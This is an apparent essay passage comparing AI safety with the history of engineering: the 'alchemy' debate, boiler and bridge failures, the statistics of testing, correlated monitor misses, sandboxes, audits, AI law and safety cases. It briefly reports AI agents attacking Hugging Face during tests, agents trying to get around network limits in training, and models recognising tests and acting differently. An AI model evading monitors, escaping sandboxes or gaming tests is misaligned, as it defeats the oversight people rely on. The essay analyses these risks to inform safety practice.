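Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar comparison in his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. He wrote that people put up buildings and bridges before civil engineering existed, and some of these structures collapsed in unforeseen ways. His main example was an ultrasound of his pregnant wife, in which a doctor told the couple that white spots indicated a higher risk of Down's syndrome. Jordan found that the statistics came from a study on a machine with lower resolution, and concluded that the spots on the newer machine were probably noise. The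 hospital was applying the rule outside its tested range, to images with higher resolution than those in the study.

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, told a large machine-learning conference that their field had "become alchemy", as Synced (2017) reported. He meant that researchers relied on tricks that worked without understanding why. He thought this was fine for a photo-sharing service but not for systems that govern health care. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Benjamin Recht called for more experiments that were simple and controlled, which mattered more to them than mathematical theory. They did not want researchers to invent less.

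Such an experiment explained one of Recht and Rahimi's own examples, in which a training run stopped working after a change in how the software rounded numbers. The failure seemed to show that the training method was fragile, but a colleague found that the software had rounded a setting from 0.999 to 1. The method divides by 1 minus a power of this setting, so it was dividing by zero. Because the cause was an ordinary bug, Recht and Rahimi withdrew the example as evidence against the method.

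In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind writes that existing theory often fails to specify when a neural network will remain reliable. There is no general way to tell whether an input is too different from the training data. He treats scaling laws as a partial exception, since they have held over many orders of magnitude. In his view, testing has replaced understanding in AI. He thinks this may be enough to make systems more capable, because developers can measure a capability and train for it. He does not think it is enough to prevent catastrophic behaviour, because good test scores do not show what a system will do outside the tests.

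### LeCun's reply and the steam engine

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called Rahimi's comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He compared Rahimi's complaint to "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz", two physicists who later worked on the theory of heat. LeCun also pointed out that demanding theory can hold back methods that work. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training them would succeed.

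The history of the steam engine supports LeCun's view of how knowledge grows. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* recounts that physicists discovered the laws of thermodynamics only after engineers had long been building and improving engines. Watt developed his engines without Carnot's work on heat engines, which was published in 1824, after Watt's death.

Boilermakers most needed to know the pressure at which a flue collapses. Thermodynamics explains how much work an engine can get from heat, but it does not give that pressure. Fairbairn measured it by crushing tubes more than fifty years after the first high-pressure engines, though his experiments were simple enough that someone could have done them much earlier. Similarly, a theory of why language models learn so well might be no help in predicting when a safety measure will stop working.

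Watt is also an awkward example for LeCun, because Watt refused to extrapolate. He opposed high-pressure steam, arguing that boilers would explode, and other engineers introduced it soon after his patent expired in 1800. He had a business to protect, and Trevithick complained that Watt and Boulton exaggerated the dangers of his engines. Still, Leveson thinks Watt's campaign and some well-publicised accidents slowed the spread of high-pressure steam in England, and that public pressure made manufacturers add safety features.

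The number of steamboat explosions rose for several decades, but the risk per mile fell. Leveson therefore overstates the lesson of this history in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) by writing that when technology gets ahead of science, the result has "always been increased risk and accidents" until science catches up. The boiler record supports building useful machines before anyone can fully explain them, but also studying how they fail before raising the pressure. Rahimi and Recht were asking for something close to this, so they and LeCun disagreed less than it seemed.

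### Testing without a theory

Engineers can find the limits of a method without explaining it, as Fairbairn did for flues up to ten feet long. Medicine provides many more examples. Nguyen points out that doctors also work with incomplete theories, yet nobody calls medicine alchemy. A theory can also give false confidence, as deflection theory did at Tacoma Narrows. An unexplained method is therefore dangerous mainly when nobody has tested it under the conditions in which people will use it.

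A drug trial is informative because future patients have bodies much like those of the people in the trial. AI models change with each generation, and people keep finding new uses for them. Testers also have to vary the right conditions, which is hard without knowing what the system depends on. Nguyen describes image classifiers that recognised cows much more reliably on grass than on a beach. A tester who had only photographs of cows in fields would not have found the problem.

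*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives several examples of AI products that failed in use. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns.

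Testing is least reliable when someone is searching for conditions the testers missed. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares early cryptography to alchemy. Before modern theory, the main evidence that a cipher was secure was that nobody was known to have broken it. The evidence for safety measures that must withstand deliberate attacks is much the same.

Developers can reply that they test every new model before release, which is a real advantage over bridge-building. But even a large test covers far fewer uses than a popular model receives. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. After 100,000 tests without a failure, a model used 100 million times a day could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day, even if the tests perfectly resembled real use. Models can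 also do harm during the tests themselves, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

### What a run of successes proves

Most engineering extrapolations succeed, and a list of disasters cannot show how likely failure is. AI developers can also say that they have scaled up their models many times without a catastrophe.

That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose each increase in scale has the same, independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe. The chance of getting through *n* increases safely is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows the largest *p* that would still give a run of *n* safe increases at least a 1 in 20 chance.

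| Successful increases in a row | Highest chance of catastrophe per increase |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

These are upper limits, and the true chance could be zero. Ten successes are too few to settle whether the chance of catastrophe per increase is one in a thousand or one in ten. Over twenty more increases, the first would mean a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe and the second an 88 per cent chance. The calculation also assumes that the next increase is no more dangerous than the last, which favours the developers.

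### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, giving people time to find and correct problems. They had earlier listed about fifty uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, for example to assess criminal risk. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They infer that organisations are already slow to adopt complex AI where mistakes have serious consequences.

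They also argue that a system must perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off long before they let it run a factory.

AI systems' good behaviour on minor tasks is a good reason not to fear that they will crudely misunderstand instructions. It is much less reassuring about failures that appear only when the stakes are higher, because the empirical rule that these systems behave well has been tested only on minor tasks. Similarly, the Tay Bridge easily carried six locomotives in fine weather but collapsed in a storm in 1879.

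Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, not development. The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence against this, since most of the agents' activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never released.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes a disaster by acting against its developers' intentions, a "speculative risk". This means that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. The paper compares it to an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled whether it would. It contrasts this with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove much of the uncertainty.

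The distinction is useful, but it does not show that speculative risks deserve less attention. In 1939, flutter at Tacoma Narrows was a speculative risk in this sense. The design would either flutter in a moderate wind or not, and engineers could have investigated this with a model before building the bridge. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also objects to giving such risks low priority as a category.

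Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means preparing to cope with surprises. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction". This is sensible advice for a technology that nobody can fully explain, provided people have time to react. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Gradual effects can also precede a sudden failure. The Tacoma bridge bounced for four months, then fell about an hour after it began to twist.

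### Differences between AI systems and structures

AI systems are easier to correct than bridges. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every user at once or add a new monitor. It can also test thousands of copies to failure at little cost, whereas Fairbairn had to make a new tube for each test. These advantages largely disappear once a developer publishes a model's parameters. Nguyen notes that nothing then prevents users from removing the model's safety measures.

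Every copy of an AI model has the same parameters, so a person who finds a way around one copy's safety measures can use it on all of them. By contrast, Comet airliner cabins built to the same design varied in strength, so the weakest failed first and the government could ground the remaining aircraft. Unlike iron, AI models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them.

AI also has no agreed measure of load or strength. An engineer can compare the pressure in a boiler with the pressure that would burst it, because both are in pounds per square inch. Nobody has a unit for how strongly a situation encourages a model to cheat, or for how strong that encouragement must be before the model does. Developers can count how often a model cheats in a particular test, but they cannot use that count to calculate a factor of safety for a different situation.

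Engineers learned from the five disasters because the damage was limited and they could rebuild. Leveson argues that as systems become more destructive, learning from accidents is no longer enough, and engineers must put more effort into preventing the first accident. People disagree about whether AI could cause irreversible harm on a large scale. If it could, improving designs after each failure would be of little use.

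Being able to withdraw an AI system easily reduces the harm from failures that people notice quickly and can undo, but it helps much less when a failure stays hidden or spreads quickly. Relying on AI safety measures outside their tested range therefore carries the same kind of risk as the engineering extrapolations, though the engineering record cannot show how large that risk is.

### Engineering remedies and their AI counterparts

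Engineers reduced the danger from incomplete knowledge in several ways, and each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Engineering remedy | AI counterpart | Main weakness of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of safety | Staged scaling | No measure of load or strength |
| Proof test | Evaluation before release | The test can itself cause harm |
| Independent inspection | Outside audit | Developers often control access |
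| Binding code | AI legislation | Few settled technical limits to write into law |

#### Factor of safety and staged scaling

Developers cannot calculate a factor of safety, but they can shorten each extrapolation through staged scaling, which means enlarging models in limited steps and checking the safety measures at each one. Claude's fixes for bad behaviour, for example, worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those used to develop them. Three steps of that size would make a model 104 times as large.

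The intermediate models need not cost much to train. If training text grows in proportion to model size, computing cost grows with the square of model size. A model 4.7 times smaller than the final one costs about one twenty-second as much, and the one before it far less, so together they add about 5 per cent to the cost of the final model. Testing them properly would probably cause more delay than training them. Staged scaling cannot help much when a dangerous ability comes from a new training method instead of greater size.

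Developers can also add a margin by using several safety measures at once, but only if the measures fail in different situations. If two monitors each miss a fraction *p* of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, both miss

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their misses are independent, 1 per cent of attacks get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5 per cent get past both, and if they have exactly the same blind spots, the second monitor adds nothing. Leveson describes aircraft makers who had separate teams write several versions of the same software, so that a majority vote would cancel out errors. Experiments cast doubt on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Monitors built from similar language models may also tend to miss the same attacks.

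Her article suggests the better principle of keeping the safety system simple and separate from whatever it controls. The software for shutting down a Canadian nuclear plant had about 6,000 lines, which its engineers could check thoroughly. The proposed system for Britain's Sizewell B had 100,000 lines and combined shutdown with ordinary control. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, removed the usual hardware safeguards because they trusted the software, and patients died from massive overdoses. Developers cannot make a large language model simple, but they can use simple barriers that do not depend on the model working correctly.

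#### Proof tests and evaluations

An AI evaluation that works like a proof test should be harder than ordinary use, with longer tasks and more determined attacks, which can make it dangerous. Engineers tested boilers and the Comet with water so that a failure would not cause an explosion. A sandbox is similarly meant to contain failures during AI tests, but in 2026 both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests reached real organisations. Developers therefore need to test the sandbox before testing a model in it.

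Just as a proof test can miss fatigue, an evaluation based on short conversations can miss problems that appear only in long ones, as happened with the Bing chatbot.

#### Inspection and outside audits

If an AI developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, as the first American steamboat inspectors did. An auditor's access can also be limited. METR's agreement with OpenAI, for example, did not cover how well the company's safeguards had worked.

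Boiler insurers had better incentives because they lost money when a boiler exploded, and they covered only equipment that was properly built and operated. Insurance could work for ordinary AI accidents, though probably not for a disaster too large for any insurer to pay for. Even an honest and well-informed auditor may miss an effect that nobody has discovered, just as an independent engineer might have missed the weak latticing in the Quebec Bridge.

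#### Binding codes and AI law

Leveson credits the higher engineering standards that Britain enforced in the late nineteenth century with a sharp fall in boiler explosions. In 1905, these explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. The comparison would be more convincing if it accounted for the number of boilers in each country, but the difference is very large.

Binding rules can also do harm. Critics blamed Britain's strict electrical regulations for slowing the spread of electricity, but British engineers replied that the rules prevented fires and injuries. Leveson warns that a badly written standard can lock in techniques that nobody has shown to work, or let manufacturers do the minimum and blame the regulator. The boiler code could specify rivet spacing because engineers had learned how rivets fail, whereas AI regulators have few numbers of that kind to specify.

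Current laws do not give AI an equivalent of the boiler code. The European Union's AI Act places strict requirements on high-risk uses, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027 and August 2028. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model's risks, but does not require them to use outside evaluators.

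### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. It suits a field without settled technical limits because the developer must explain why its method is good enough, so the regulator does not have to prescribe one. Leveson similarly proposed in 1992 that software standards should set general criteria for an acceptable method and leave the choice of method open.

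A safety case for testing a model's hacking ability might make these claims:

- The model cannot reach the internet. Engineers have checked every connection, and an outside team has tried to break out.
- If the model does get out, a monitor will alert staff within five minutes. The developer has measured this in unannounced drills.
- The staff on duty can stop the test immediately and have the authority to do so.
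- These claims apply to models below a stated level of ability and to tests lasting no more than a day.

The last claim records the tested range. If a new model is more capable or a test runs for a week, the developer needs new evidence before going ahead. A safety case like this would probably have caught Anthropic's open internet connection, because someone would have had to check it. It might not have revealed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's shared service, but it would have made the company's assumptions about it easier to challenge.

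In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. These would cover problems that arise during training, which tests before release can miss. In May, OpenAI's agents were already trying to get around network limits while they were being trained.

People can also use a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for thirty years. They had used an empirical rule in place of the evidence that the safety case was supposed to provide. One protection is an independent reviewer who looks for what the argument has left out and has the power to stop the work until the developer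 has an answer.
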